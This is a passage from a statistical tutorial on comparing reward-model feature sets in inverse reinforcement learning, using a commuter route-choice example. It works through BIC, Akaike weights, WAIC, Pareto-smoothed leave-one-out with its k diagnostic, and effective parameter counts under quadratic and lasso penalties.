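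2. Replace log L(θ) near its peak with a parabola of curvature J. The likelihood then has the shape of a bell curve. If the bell is narrow, the prior is nearly constant across it.
3. Work out the volume under the bell. The log marginal likelihood is approximately log L + log π(θ̂) + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log|J|, where |J| is the determinant of J, the product of its eigenvalues.
4. If each of the n units adds a similar amount of information, log|J| equals k log n plus a term that does not grow with n.
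5. Drop every term that stays constant as n grows. This leaves log L − (k/2) log n, and multiplying by −2 gives BIC.

With n units, the data narrow the plausible range of each weight in proportion to 1/√n. Only that fraction of the prior predicts the record well, so each weight lowers the log marginal likelihood by ½ log n, which is the source of BIC's penalty.

Some papers don't multiply by −2. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), for example, defines BIC as log L − (k/2) log n, so higher values are better. With n = 400, the commuters' values would be −236.0 for A and −240.5 for B, so choosing the lower value would wrongly select B.

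The derivation requires J to have full rank, because a zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and its logarithm infinite. The analyst should therefore remove redundant weights first. The approximation also fails for a weight that grows without bound, like the toll weight in the previous section.

A wrong model affects BIC less than AIC. Lv and Liu derive a generalised BIC that subtracts log|J⁻¹I|. If the score variance is twice the curvature, this lowers the penalty by 0.69 points per weight, which is small compared with the usual 5.99 at n = 400. A second version gives feature sets with noisier estimates a lower prior probability, and also adds the trace of J⁻¹I. Set A stays ahead of B under both versions at n = 400.

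### The prior that BIC implies

Dropping the constant terms from BIC amounts to choosing a prior, even though none appears in the formula. Those terms cancel exactly for a normal prior centred on the fitted weights with covariance nJ⁻¹. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes this unit information prior as equivalent to one imaginary observation. BIC's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with this prior, but generally does not shrink with others, although it becomes small relative to the total. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) offers a similar interpretation, in which the analyst uses about one observation to form the prior and the rest to compute the marginal likelihood.

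The choice of n determines how wide the prior is. In the 400-decision example, J was 89 for a feature that differs by one between the roads. If the unit is a decision, n is 400 and the prior standard deviation of the feature's weight is √(400/89), or about 2.1. In roughly a third of draws from that prior, the feature's effect on the odds of choosing a road differs from the fitted effect by a factor of more than 8. If the unit is a person, n is 20, the standard deviation is √(20/89), or 0.47, and the factor is 1.6.

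For someone who expects scenery to influence commuting only mildly, if at all, 0.47 is the more reasonable prior. At n = 400, BIC's gap of 9.0 corresponds to odds of about 89 to 1 in favour of set A, even though the best-fitting version of set B makes the record about 90 times as probable. Much of that evidence against B comes from a wide prior that few transport researchers would choose deliberately. For an analyst with a defensible prior, computing the marginal likelihood directly with that prior is better than adjusting n until BIC implies a similar one.

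### Which n to use

The derivation of BIC assumes that all units add similar, independent information. Shen and González (2021), in *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models*, point out that repeated measurements of the same person violate this assumption, and they replace n with an effective sample size.

Statistical packages define n differently. Cho and colleagues found that SPSS, R and Mplus use the total number of observations, while SAS's MIXED procedure uses the number of groups. Textbooks also disagree. In toxicology, *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models* (2024) sets n to the number of dose groups.

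Cho and colleagues worked out how quickly information accumulates in linear mixed models, in which some effects vary from group to group. In the commuter example, every decision adds information about a weight that everyone shares, so the penalty for that weight is log 400. If a weight varies from person to person, observing the same twenty people on more mornings gives more precise estimates of their individual weights but adds little information about the population average. The penalty is therefore log 20 for both that average and the variance around it.

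On this reasoning, n = 400 is right for the fits in the table, because both feature sets assume shared weights. The tie at n = 20 combines a likelihood that assumes the commuters are identical with a penalty that assumes they differ. Letting the weights vary between commuters does not justify the tie either, because each of set B's three extra features would then need an average and a variance. Those six extra parameters at 3.0 points each add 18.0 points, the same as three shared weights at n = 400, because 400 is 20 squared. The log-likelihoods would change too, so B could still come out ahead, but it would need to fit better by 18 points instead of 9.

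Reducing n is also a poor way to correct for correlated choices. When people differ, irrelevant features each improve the pooled fit by more than half a unit, as the Takeuchi calculation showed, so set B should face a larger penalty. Reducing n from 400 to 20 instead halves its BIC penalty.

The number of people is the right n for some questions. Suppose the analyst lets the scenery weight vary between commuters and asks whether it rises with age. Only more commuters can add much information about that trend, so with 20 commuters its penalty is log 20. Cho and colleagues derived this rule for linear models, so it applies to choice probabilities only by analogy. It requires that people differ and that each makes enough decisions to show the difference. If the model lets a weight vary when it is in fact the same for everyone, their derivation gives a larger penalty.

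The two values of n can differ greatly in practice. Solomyak, Sharp and Eldar (2022), in *Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice*, studied how 27 people learned the values of images in an experiment with 3,556 trials. Their BIC counts parameters at the group level but sets n to the number of choices. If every person completed every trial, the penalty is 11.5 points per parameter, compared with 3.3 if n is 27. Changing n therefore shifts the gap between two models by 8.2 points for each parameter by which they differ. A rival model in which learned values faded between presentations was 220 points worse. Changing n could reverse that result only if the models differed by at least 27 parameters, so their conclusion looks unlikely to depend on the choice. The commuters' comparison is much more sensitive to n because the gap is only 9 points.

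Farashahi and Soltani (2021), in *Computational mechanisms of distributed value representations and mixed learning strategies*, fitted 24 learning models to each participant's choices separately and compared AIC and BIC per trial. Fitting each commuter separately would require 40 weights in total under set A and 100 under set B. Each fit would use 20 decisions, so the total BIC penalty would be 180 points higher for B than for A. The commuters' BIC gap of 9.0 at n = 400 is 0.0225 per trial.

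### Akaike weights

Akaike weights turn AIC values into shares that add up to one. For each feature set, let Δ be its AIC minus the lowest AIC among the candidates. Its weight is

w = exp(−Δ/2) / (sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all candidates)

Set A has Δ = 3, so exp(−Δ/2) = exp(−1.5) = 0.22. Its weight is 0.22/1.22 = 0.18, and set B's is 0.82. Analysts sometimes use these weights to average the predictions of several models. The same formula applied to BIC gives approximate posterior probabilities, assuming the feature sets were equally probable beforehand. Set A's posterior probability is 0.99 with n = 400 and 0.50 with n = 20.

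AIC estimates predictive accuracy and ignores how plausible each feature set was beforehand, so the weight of 0.82 is not the probability that commuters care about scenery, hills or lights. The weights also ignore most of the uncertainty in the AIC difference. Part of the log-likelihood depends on how easy the recorded decisions happen to be to predict, and the variance of that part grows with n. Much of this variation cancels when two sets are scored on the same decisions, but some remains unless their predictions are identical.

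With enough data, Akaike weights usually approach 0 or 1, because a difference in average accuracy adds up over decisions. Suppose the commuters' record grew to 4,000 decisions and set B kept the same average advantage. The log-likelihood gap would rise from 4.5 to 45, and the AIC gap from 3 to 84. Set A's weight would fall below one in a billion billion. This extreme weight would reflect near-certainty that set B is better, even though its advantage per decision would be as small as before.

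When two feature sets are non-nested, chance alone can give one of them a weight close to 1. Suppose both sets predict equally well on average, but the difference between their log scores on a single decision has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 40,000 independent decisions, the difference between their total log scores has a standard deviation of 40, so one set will usually receive almost all the weight.

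Because set A is nested in set B, B's AIC can exceed A's by at most 6 points, so A's weight cannot rise above 0.95, however many decisions the analyst collects. If B's extra features are irrelevant and the model is otherwise correct, B will still have the lower AIC in about 11% of large samples.

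## Computing WAIC and leave-one-out from posterior draws

Unlike AIC and BIC, WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation use the whole posterior, the distribution over weights that remain plausible after fitting. Both estimate elpd, and neither needs a count of identifiable parameters. One fit per feature set is usually enough for both. Vehtari and colleagues described the standard computations and implemented them in the R package loo. ArviZ offers the leave-one-out computation in Python.

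### One row per draw, one column per decision

For a reward model, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a prior for the weights, using units in which its width makes sense.
2. Draw S sets of weights from the posterior. The usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights in small steps and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A typical run keeps 4,000 draws.
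3. For each draw, solve the planning problem for Q and V, then compute log P(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for every recorded decision.
4. Store the results in a table with S rows and n columns.
5. Compute the scores from the columns.

For 4,000 draws and the commuters' 400 decisions, the table holds 1.6 million numbers, or about 13 megabytes. Step 2 takes most of the computing time because the sampler has to solve the planning problem every time it evaluates a set of weights. If one solution takes 0.05 seconds, the extra pass in step 3 takes a little over three minutes. A program that saves the log probabilities while sampling can skip this pass.

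Two shortcuts in step 3 give wrong answers. Averaging the weights and solving once discards the spread between draws, which both scores depend on. Storing Q without subtracting V also fails, because V changes from draw to draw.

Redundant weights do not affect the scores, because shifting the earlier free reward table in any of its 25 undetectable directions leaves every stored log probability unchanged. The prior must still be proper, or the sampler will drift along those directions indefinitely. A proper prior also keeps the toll weight finite when nobody in the record took an available toll road.

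### WAIC and its variance penalty

WAIC starts from the log pointwise predictive density, or lpd, which scores the recorded decisions with the posterior that was fitted to them:

lpd = sum over decisions of log(average over draws of P(aᵢ|sᵢ))

This is too optimistic for the same reason as the maximised log-likelihood. The correction is an effective number of parameters:

p_waic = sum over decisions of the variance, across draws, of log P(aᵢ|sᵢ)

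WAIC = −2 × (lpd − p_waic)

The variance works as a penalty because it combines how uncertain the weights are with how strongly each decision's log probability depends on them. In the example of 400 decisions at the invented junction, one weight applies to a feature that is one unit higher on the faster road. The curvature of the log-likelihood was about 89, so with a weak prior the posterior variance of the weight is about 1/89. A small increase in the weight raises the log probability of the faster road by 0.33 times the increase and lowers that of the slower road by 0.67 times the increase. Squaring these slopes and dividing by 89 gives a log probability variance of about 0.001 for each decision to take the faster road and 0.005 for each decision to take the slower. If 268 decisions went to the faster road and 132 to the slower, the variances add up to about 1, which is AIC's penalty for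 one weight.

With weak priors and shared weights, the commuters' WAIC should therefore be close to their AIC, about 464 for set A and 461 for set B. A stronger prior narrows the posterior and reduces the penalty.

Older Bayesian software often prints DIC, which evaluates the likelihood at the posterior mean. Vehtari and colleagues warn that DIC can give a negative estimate of the effective number of parameters and is undefined for models with redundant parameters.

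### Leave-one-out without refitting

Leave-one-out predicts each decision from a posterior fitted to all the others:

elpd_loo = sum over decisions of log p(yᵢ | all decisions except i)

Done literally, this takes 400 refits for the commuters. Importance sampling avoids them by reusing the draws from the full posterior with new weights. By Bayes' rule, the posterior without decision i is proportional to the full posterior divided by P(aᵢ|sᵢ). Each draw therefore gets an importance ratio of 1/P(aᵢ|sᵢ), so draws that made the decision look unlikely count for more once it is gone. The weighted average of P then simplifies to

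p(yᵢ | all decisions except i) ≈ 1 / (average over draws of 1/P(aᵢ|sᵢ))

Suppose four draws give one recorded decision probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Draw | P | log P | 1/P | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.25 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 1.67 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 1.43 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 10.00 | 69.7% |

The average of P is 0.55, so the in-sample log score is −0.60. The average of 1/P is 3.59, which gives a leave-one-out probability of 0.28 and a log score of −1.28. The variance of log P is 0.95, so the WAIC score for this decision is −0.60 − 0.95 = −1.55 on the log scale.

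Four draws only illustrate the arithmetic. One of them carries 70% of the weight, so a fifth draw could change the leave-one-out score a lot. The variance also depends on whether the program divides by S − 1, as loo does, or by S. Dividing by S, which is four here, gives a variance of 0.72 and a WAIC score of −1.31, close to the leave-one-out score. With 4,000 draws, the choice makes no visible difference.

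The variance of 0.95 would be a warning sign in a real fit too. In simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found WAIC unreliable when the variance for any single unit exceeded 0.4, though this threshold isn't derived from theory. They also expanded WAIC and leave-one-out as series and found that the first three terms agree. WAIC's remaining terms match those of the lpd, so WAIC is biased towards the in-sample score when those terms aren't negligible. This happens with weak priors and with units that strongly influence the posterior.

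WAIC and leave-one-out agree in the limit of infinite data, but leave-one-out has a better diagnostic. Merkle (2026), in *Nuances of Information Criteria for Bayesian Psychometric Models*, prefers it for that reason. The loo package prints a warning that recommends leave-one-out when the posterior variance of any observation's log-likelihood exceeds 0.4.

Leave-one-out has its own effective number of parameters:

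p_loo = lpd − elpd_loo

For the worked decision it is 0.68. If the model is right and the prior is weak, p_loo summed over a whole record should be close to the number of identifiable parameters. For set A, a p_loo of 2 would be normal, but 12 would suggest a problem with the model or the estimate.

### Pareto smoothing and the k diagnostic

Leaving out a decision usually widens the posterior, so few draws from the full posterior fall where the ratios are largest. Soft-optimal models are vulnerable to this because 1/P = exp(V − Q) can grow exponentially as the weights change. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) shows that the problem occurs even in simple models. In a simulation with two exponential distributions, the raw estimates still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

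Their remedy, PSIS, replaces the largest ratios with values from a smooth curve. For each left-out unit:

1. Take the M largest ratios, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. With 4,000 draws, M is 190.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. This is a standard curve for the upper tail of a distribution, and its shape parameter is k.
3. Replace the M ratios, in order, with the values of the fitted curve at the probabilities (1 − ½)/M, (2 − ½)/M and so on up to (M − ½)/M.
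4. Cut any value that exceeds the largest raw ratio down to that ratio.
5. Use the resulting weights w to average P over the draws.

The score is then

elpd_psis-loo = sum over decisions of log[(sum over draws of w × P) / (sum over draws of w)]

A larger k means the tail thins out more slowly. Far into the tail, the probability that a ratio exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(−1/k), so doubling x divides that probability by four when k is 0.5 but only by two when k is 1.

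| k | Raw ratios | PSIS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Finite variance | Reliable, and very stable below about 0.33 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Infinite variance, finite mean | Usable, but converges more slowly |
| 0.7 to 1 | Infinite variance, finite mean | Too slow and unstable to trust |
| 1 or more | No finite mean | Possibly badly biased |

The 2024 journal version of the method lowers the limit for short runs. An estimate passes if k is below the lower of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws. The limit is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for about 2,200 or more. Equivalently, a given k requires 10^(1/(1 − k)) draws. This is about 2,200 draws for a k of 0.7 and ten billion for a k of 0.9, so running the sampler for longer is rarely a practical way to fix a high k.

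A high k means that the posterior would change a lot if the unit were left out, so the leave-one-out estimate for that unit is unreliable. The feature set may still predict the unit well. Units with a high k are worth checking in the raw data. For example, a commuter who drove 40 minutes out of the way may have been going to the dentist, or the GPS trace may have snapped to the wrong road.

### Repairing a high k

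If only a few units fail, Vehtari and colleagues recommend refitting the model without each one and scoring that unit directly. Each refit takes about as much computation as the original fit. When more than K units fail, they suggest K-fold cross-validation. The analyst splits the units into K groups, often 10, and fits the model K times, each time leaving out a different group and scoring it. Each fit uses slightly less data than the full model did, which biases the estimate, but with 10 or more groups this bias is typically small compared with the noise in the estimate.

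Sometimes the model itself should be fixed. A soft-optimal commuter almost never takes a terrible road, but real commuters occasionally miss an exit. If the model includes a 0.02 probability that the commuter picks between two roads at random, no recorded decision can have a probability below 0.01, and no ratio can exceed 100. This allowance changes the behaviour model, so every candidate feature set should get the same one.

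Other repairs keep the model and move the draws. Moment matching, which Paananen and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2021, shifts all the draws so that their average equals the importance-weighted average. It can then match the variances and correlations too. In the four-draw example, suppose the log odds of the recorded road equal a single reward weight. The draws of that weight are then 1.39, 0.41, 0.85 and −2.20. Their plain average is 0.11 and their weighted average is −1.28, so the first step moves every draw down by 1.39. The analyst then computes new ratios for the moved draws and checks whether k has fallen.

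Computing the new ratios requires the posterior density at the moved weights, which depends on the likelihood of the whole record. For a reward model, this means solving the planning problem again for every moved draw. With 4,000 draws at 0.05 seconds each, one attempt takes about three minutes per failing unit. A refit usually takes far longer because a sampler solves the planning problem many times for each draw it keeps.

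Chang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbative adaptive importance sampling for Bayesian LOO cross-validation*, add several other moves. One shifts the draws only part of the way to the weighted average. Another moves each draw against the gradient of the left-out unit's log-likelihood, which partly undoes the pull that the unit had on the fit:

new θ = θ − h × (gradient of log p(yᵢ|θ))

Here h is a small step size. For a linear reward, most fitting programs already compute this gradient when they search for the best weights. Because the gradient differs from draw to draw, this move can adapt to a skewed posterior that a uniform shift would misrepresent. Chang and colleagues report that no single move was best, but that combining moves nearly eliminated the need to refit. They tested classification, count and survival models, so we don't yet know how well the moves work for a reward with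 a planner inside.

A mixture proposal changes the distribution that the sampler draws from in the first place. The sampler targets

(full posterior) × (sum over all units j of 1/p(yⱼ|θ))

The analyst can sample from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors. The importance weight for unit i is then 1/p(yᵢ|θ) divided by the sum of 1/p(yⱼ|θ) over all units, so it never exceeds 1. This requires running the sampler again, but only once for all units. For reward models, each step takes little extra computation because the planning solution already provides every p(yⱼ|θ).

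### Very large records

With millions of decisions, even the stored table becomes a burden. Magnusson, Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Bayesian Model Comparison in Large Data*, compute a cheap approximate score for every unit and an accurate one for a random subsample. The difference estimator combines them:

elpd ≈ (sum of cheap scores over all n units) + (n/m) × (sum over the m sampled units of accurate score − cheap score)

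Suppose the fast scores give set B an advantage of 900 over 100,000 decisions. In a random sample of 1,000 decisions, the accurate advantage is smaller than the fast one by an average of 0.001 per decision. Scaled to all 100,000 decisions, the correction is −100, so the estimated advantage is 800. If the differences in the sample have a standard deviation of 0.01, subsampling adds a standard error of about 31. This is separate from the uncertainty due to the limited record, which a later section covers.

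The quickly computed score can be either WAIC or the log probability at a single set of fitted weights. The log probability leaves out the penalty for flexibility, so it requires a larger subsample when a feature set is complex. Magnusson and colleagues sample units with equal probability so that the same subsample works for every candidate. In *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting*, a tutorial for psychologists, Kelter (2020) explains an earlier scheme that picks units in proportion to a score from the model. That scheme suits one model at a time but would require a new subsample for each feature set.

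If all trips end at the same place, subsampling saves less planning time than these figures suggest, because one solution of Q and V covers every decision. It saves much more when commuters have thousands of destinations, each with its own planning problem.

### Leaving out a whole person

When the unit of observation is the person, leave-one-out removes one commuter at a time. With shared weights, we sum the table's columns for each commuter, which leaves 20 columns instead of 400, and compute the scores as before.

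Computing p_waic person by person also accounts for correlation that decision-level scores leave out. In the earlier example with commuters split between 62% and 38%, p_waic for the scenery weight is about 1 when computed by decision and about 2.1 when computed by person, which is in line with the Takeuchi calculation.

Suppose this ratio is 2 for every weight in both feature sets. Takeuchi's criterion then put set A ahead by 3 points. The person-level Bayesian scores are less severe, because they average over plausible weights instead of relying on one fitted set. In large samples with a weak prior, they come to

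log L − ½ × (k + trace)

where k is again the number of parameters, as it was for AIC. Set A scores −230.0 − 3.0 and set B scores −225.5 − 7.5, so both come to −233.0. Twenty people are too few to trust this approximation closely, but it shows how little of set B's apparent lead survives a change in the unit.

Leaving out a whole person instead of a single decision raises the Pareto k because it removes more information. With 400 decisions and an even split between the two roads, the posterior standard deviation of the scenery weight is 0.1, and the log probability of a single choice has a variance of only 0.0025 across draws. For a commuter who chose the scenic road on 19 mornings when the model expected 10, the log probability of the whole record has a variance of about 0.81, which is more than 300 times as large and twice the warning level for WAIC.

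The problem becomes much worse when every commuter has their own weights. The full posterior for one commuter's weights is based on 20 of that commuter's decisions. Without those decisions, only the population distribution informs the weights, and it is far wider. The existing draws cover little of it, so k is often well above 0.7.

The solution is to integrate out the person-specific weights before scoring, using the averaging already described for a new commuter. Let m be the population average of the weights and τ their spread. For each posterior draw of m and τ, compute

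p(record of person j | m, τ) = average, over weights θ drawn from the population distribution, of the product of P(a|s,θ) over person j's decisions

The logarithm of this average goes into the table, with one column per person. The draws then contain only population-level parameters, which change much less when one person is left out.

In the earlier example, half the commuters take the scenic road with probability 90% and half with probability 10%. If one of them took it on 18 of 20 mornings, the log probability of that record is −6.50 using that person's own probability of 0.9. Integrating over the two groups gives −7.19, because the person's group is unknown before any choices are seen. A model that gives everyone 50% scores −13.86. The difference of 0.69 between the first two scores is the penalty for predicting someone whose choices have not been seen, and a score that conditions on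 the person's own weights omits it.

Merkle calls the first kind of score conditional and the second marginal. In earlier work, he and his colleagues found that conditional criteria generally favoured more complex models, and gave two examples in which the two kinds selected different models. The marginal versions also had less simulation noise. Conditional scores are right for predicting next month's trips by the same twenty commuters, but many researchers get them without choosing them because, according to Merkle, models written in Stan and the popular R package brms produce them by default. To tell which kind a score is, he suggests looking at the effective number of parameters. A value near the ordinary parameter count points to a marginal score, and one near the number of observations usually points to a conditional score.

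Integration can take a lot of computation for a reward model, because every θ needs its own planning solution. With two weights, the analyst can solve once on a fixed 30 × 30 grid. If the commuters share a destination, the analyst can reuse these 900 solutions for every person and posterior draw, because only the population density over the grid changes. Set B has five weights, so the same grid would need 24 million points, and it is better to draw a few thousand sets of weights from a broad distribution, solve each once and reweight them for each m and τ. Merkle shows that crude numerical integration makes the criteria imprecise, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a finer grid or more samples.

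### A bandit study that scores participants

Few published IRL studies use PSIS-LOO. Most of the relevant examples come from related models of learning and choice, where a learning rule supplies the values without planning. The scoring problem is otherwise the same.

*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares people with language models on bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In the two-option task, 45 people each played 20 games of 10 rounds. In three of the candidate models, the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with a weighted sum of features, much like in a one-step soft-optimal policy. The simplest uses only the option's estimated value, the second adds the uncertainty of that estimate, and the third adds whether the player chose the same option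 last time. A fourth model uses a probit formula instead. Each person has their own weights, drawn from a population distribution.

The human scores per choice, where higher is better, were as follows.

| Features | Leave-one-out score per choice | Over 9,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.393 | −3,537 |
| Value, uncertainty | −0.346 | −3,114 |
| Value, uncertainty, repetition | −0.335 | −3,015 |
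| Probit model | −0.329 | −2,961 |

The last column multiplies the published scores by 45 × 20 × 10 choices, so rounding alone could shift each entry by 4 or 5.

Zhang and colleagues aim to predict each participant from a model fitted to everyone else. They approximate this by summing each participant's log-likelihood over all rounds and applying PSIS with ArviZ. They do not mention integrating out the person-specific weights. If the sums condition on those weights, a posterior based on 200 of a person's own choices must be reweighted to approximate one based on none of them. PSIS is most likely to fail in this situation, and a failed estimate would overstate how well the richer models predict new participants.

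The likely effect on the ranking depends on the gap between the models' scores. Adding uncertainty improves the total by about 420, or more than 9 per person, which is hard to explain away. Adding repetition improves it by only about 100, or 2.2 per person. In the scenic example, not knowing a stranger's group worsened the score by 0.69. The same loss per person here would remove about 31 of the 100, and a loss of 2 per person would remove 90. Supporting the repetition feature therefore requires the Pareto k values or, better, integrated scores. Refitting 45 times, leaving out a different participant each time, would also settle the question.

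The published table omits standard errors on the grounds that the scores are per data point and meant for relative comparison. The scores are still uncertain after being divided by 9,000, and the standard error of each difference could have been divided by the same number.

### Agreement and disagreement in published scores

WAIC and leave-one-out can be almost identical when each person makes one choice and the model has few parameters. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran an experiment based on Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take only a closed box, or take the box and a guaranteed dollar. The box held three dollars if an AI system or a random device had supposedly predicted that they would take only the box. The candidate models differ in whether people treat their own choice as evidence about what is in the box.

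| Model | LOO | WAIC | WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 830.39 | 830.39 | 415.20 |
| Causal reasoning | 729.20 | 729.20 | 366.74 |
| Evidential reasoning | 716.01 | 716.01 | 360.02 |
| Mixture of the two | 712.95 | 712.94 | 359.43 |

Lower is better in every column, but the columns use different scales. The random model has no parameters, so its score of 830.39 is that of 599 coin tosses on the −2 log scale. Its WBIC is half as large because WBIC, Watanabe's estimate of the marginal likelihood, is reported here without the factor of 2. On the plain log scale, the mixture scores better than evidential reasoning by 1.53 in leave-one-out and by 0.59 in WBIC.

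The mixture has three free parameters and is fit to roughly 600 people, so the average variance term should be around 0.005 and no single person can change the fit much. The approximations behind both scores work well under those conditions. The scores' agreement to within 0.01 doesn't show whether a lead of 1.53 is larger than chance would produce.

The forum thread *LOO and reinforcement learning models* contains an example at the other extreme. A user fitted three learning models to the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay best. The software, hBayesDM, reported both criteria on the −2 scale.

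| Model | LOO | WAIC | LOO minus WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 13,843.60 | 13,766.99 | 76.61 |
| PVL-decay | 14,874.28 | 14,824.94 | 49.34 |
| PVL-delta | 15,184.34 | 15,144.29 | 40.05 |

Nearly all the Pareto k values for the best model were above 0.7, so neither its WAIC nor its leave-one-out score is reliable. WAIC is lower than leave-one-out for every model, as expected from its bias towards the in-sample score. The gap between the two scores differs by up to 37 points across models, so the bias does not cancel when models are compared.

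The ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves. ORL leads PVL-decay by 1,031 points in leave-one-out and by 1,058 in WAIC, and both leads are much larger than the 77-point disagreement. But k values are high for nearly every unit, so the true leave-one-out scores could differ from the two estimates by more than the estimates differ from each other. The reported LOO weight for PVL-decay, about 10⁻²²⁴, is therefore far more precise than the evidence supports. This output could not be used to rank two feature sets that differed by 30 points.

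The user suspected that the values were high because trials in a learning task depend on earlier ones. One reply points out that leave-one-out does not require independent trials, and that PSIS can fail even where exact leave-one-out would work. If the software scores whole participants while conditioning on their own parameters, that alone could produce the high values. Other replies recommend choosing what to leave out based on whether the model should predict a participant's next trial or a new participant. For new participants, K-fold cross-validation with whole participants in each fold avoids importance sampling, as long as the held-out participants' scores average over the population distribution of weights.

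## Counting parameters in penalised and Gaussian-process rewards

Many IRL programs produce neither a maximum-likelihood fit nor a set of posterior draws. Some add a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and others let the reward be any smooth function of the features. In both cases, the number of parameters overstates how closely the reward can fit the record. A scenery weight that a strong penalty holds near zero adds very little flexibility, but AIC still adds the full two points for it.

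AIC's derivation starts from the peak of the log-likelihood, where the slope is zero. A penalised fit stops short of that peak, where the slope of the log-likelihood equals the slope of the penalty. *A simple data-driven method to optimise the penalty strengths of penalised models* (2022) shows that this nonzero slope changes the correction, so the ordinary parameter count must be replaced by an effective number of parameters. *Model selection via Bayesian information capacity designs for generalised linear models* (2016) notes that plain AIC over-penalises larger models after a penalised fit when the sample is small. BIC has the same problem because its derivation also expands the log-likelihood around its peak.

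### Quadratic penalties

A quadratic penalty subtracts ½λθ² from the log-likelihood for each weight θ, where λ sets the strength. This is equivalent to a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. For a single weight, let h be the curvature of the log-likelihood and θ̂ its unpenalised peak. The penalised fit is then

θ̃ = θ̂ × h/(h + λ)

To find the effective count, let θ₀ again be the weight that would predict best with unlimited data, and let u be the slope of the log-likelihood at θ₀.

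1. On the recorded decisions, moving from θ₀ to θ̃ changes the log-likelihood by u(θ̃ − θ₀) − ½h(θ̃ − θ₀)².
2. On new decisions, the chance slope averages zero, so only −½h(θ̃ − θ₀)² remains.
3. The score on the record is therefore too high by the average of u(θ̃ − θ₀).
4. Since θ̂ = θ₀ + u/h, the part of θ̃ that varies with u is u/(h + λ). If the model is correct, u² averages h, so the excess averages h/(h + λ).

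With several weights and the same λ for all of them, the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix give directions that can be treated separately. The effective number of parameters is

sum over eigenvalues h of h/(h + λ)

For a reward with four weights and λ = 1, it might work out as follows.

| Eigenvalue h | h/(h + 1) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 |
| Total | 2.49 |

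AIC's penalty falls from 8 points to 4.98. Its log-likelihood is evaluated at the penalised weights, without the penalty term. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) credits the formula for the count to David MacKay (1992) and interprets the count as the number of parameters the data have determined. Ten times as much data of the same kind would multiply every eigenvalue by ten and raise the count to 3.40. A redundant direction has an eigenvalue of zero and adds nothing to the count, so the free reward table with 100 entries can never count for more than 75 parameters.

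The value of λ must match the formula. If a program subtracts λθ² without the ½, the formula needs twice the program's λ. If the program also averages the log-likelihood over decisions, that value must be multiplied by n, so a setting of 0.01 with 400 decisions becomes 8. The penalty, like a prior, depends on the features' units. Measuring time in hours instead of minutes multiplies its penalty by 3,600, so it is best to put the features on a common scale before fitting any candidate.

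When the penalty differs between weights, the count becomes

trace[(H + S)⁻¹H]

where H is the curvature matrix and S the penalty matrix. If the model is wrong, the variance of the score replaces the second H, as in Takeuchi's trace. Some penalties act only on bends in a smooth function, so a straight line escapes them entirely. *Modelling tree survival for investigating climate change effects* (2022) notes that even an infinitely strong penalty of this kind usually leaves the term in the model, and adds a second penalty that can remove it.

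### Estimating the strength of the penalty

The formula treats λ as fixed in advance, but analysts usually estimate it from the same data. Suppose they do this for a single scenery weight by maximising the marginal likelihood. Let z be the unpenalised weight divided by its standard error. If z lies between −1 and 1, the estimated penalty is infinite and the weight is zero. Otherwise the effective count is 1 − 1/z², and including scenery lowers AIC by

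(z − 1/z)²

This is never negative, so AIC never rejects the feature once its weight is nonzero. An irrelevant feature would be included about 32% of the time, compared with 16% under ordinary AIC.

*Modelling tree survival* cites work by Greven and Kneib showing that the criterion can perform poorly because it ignores uncertainty about λ. *Smoothing parameter and model selection for general smooth models* (2015) corrects this by replacing (H + S)⁻¹ in the trace with a covariance matrix that includes this uncertainty. According to *The Mixed-Sparse-Smooth-Model Toolbox (MSSM)* (2025), the corrected count markedly improved model selection in simulations. For comparing feature sets with estimated penalties, the better options are therefore the corrected count or leave-one-out on draws that vary λ along with the weights.

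Putting the effective count into BIC does not solve the corresponding problem there. The quadratic penalty already specifies a prior, so the analyst can approximate the log marginal likelihood directly:

log L(θ̃) − ½λ × (sum of squared weights) − ½ × (sum of log(1 + h/λ))

For the four eigenvalues above, the last term is −3.90. With n = 400, BIC would subtract 12.0 on the log scale if k were 4 and 7.5 if k were 2.49. Neither number reflects the prior the analyst used.

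### L1 penalties and the count of non-zero weights

An L1 penalty (the lasso) subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It sets some weights to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that the number of non-zero weights is an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom, which play the role of k in linear regression.

This is surprising because the fit also uses the data to select which weights to keep. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) explains that the flexibility gained by selecting features exactly cancels, on average, the flexibility lost by shrinking their weights. Suppose the record includes 20 irrelevant, uncorrelated features, and the fit keeps those whose estimated weights are more than two standard errors from zero. It keeps 0.91 of them on average. If it leaves the retained weights at full size,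 it uses 5.2 effective parameters. The L1 fit also shrinks each retained weight towards zero by two standard errors, so it uses only 0.91 effective parameters.

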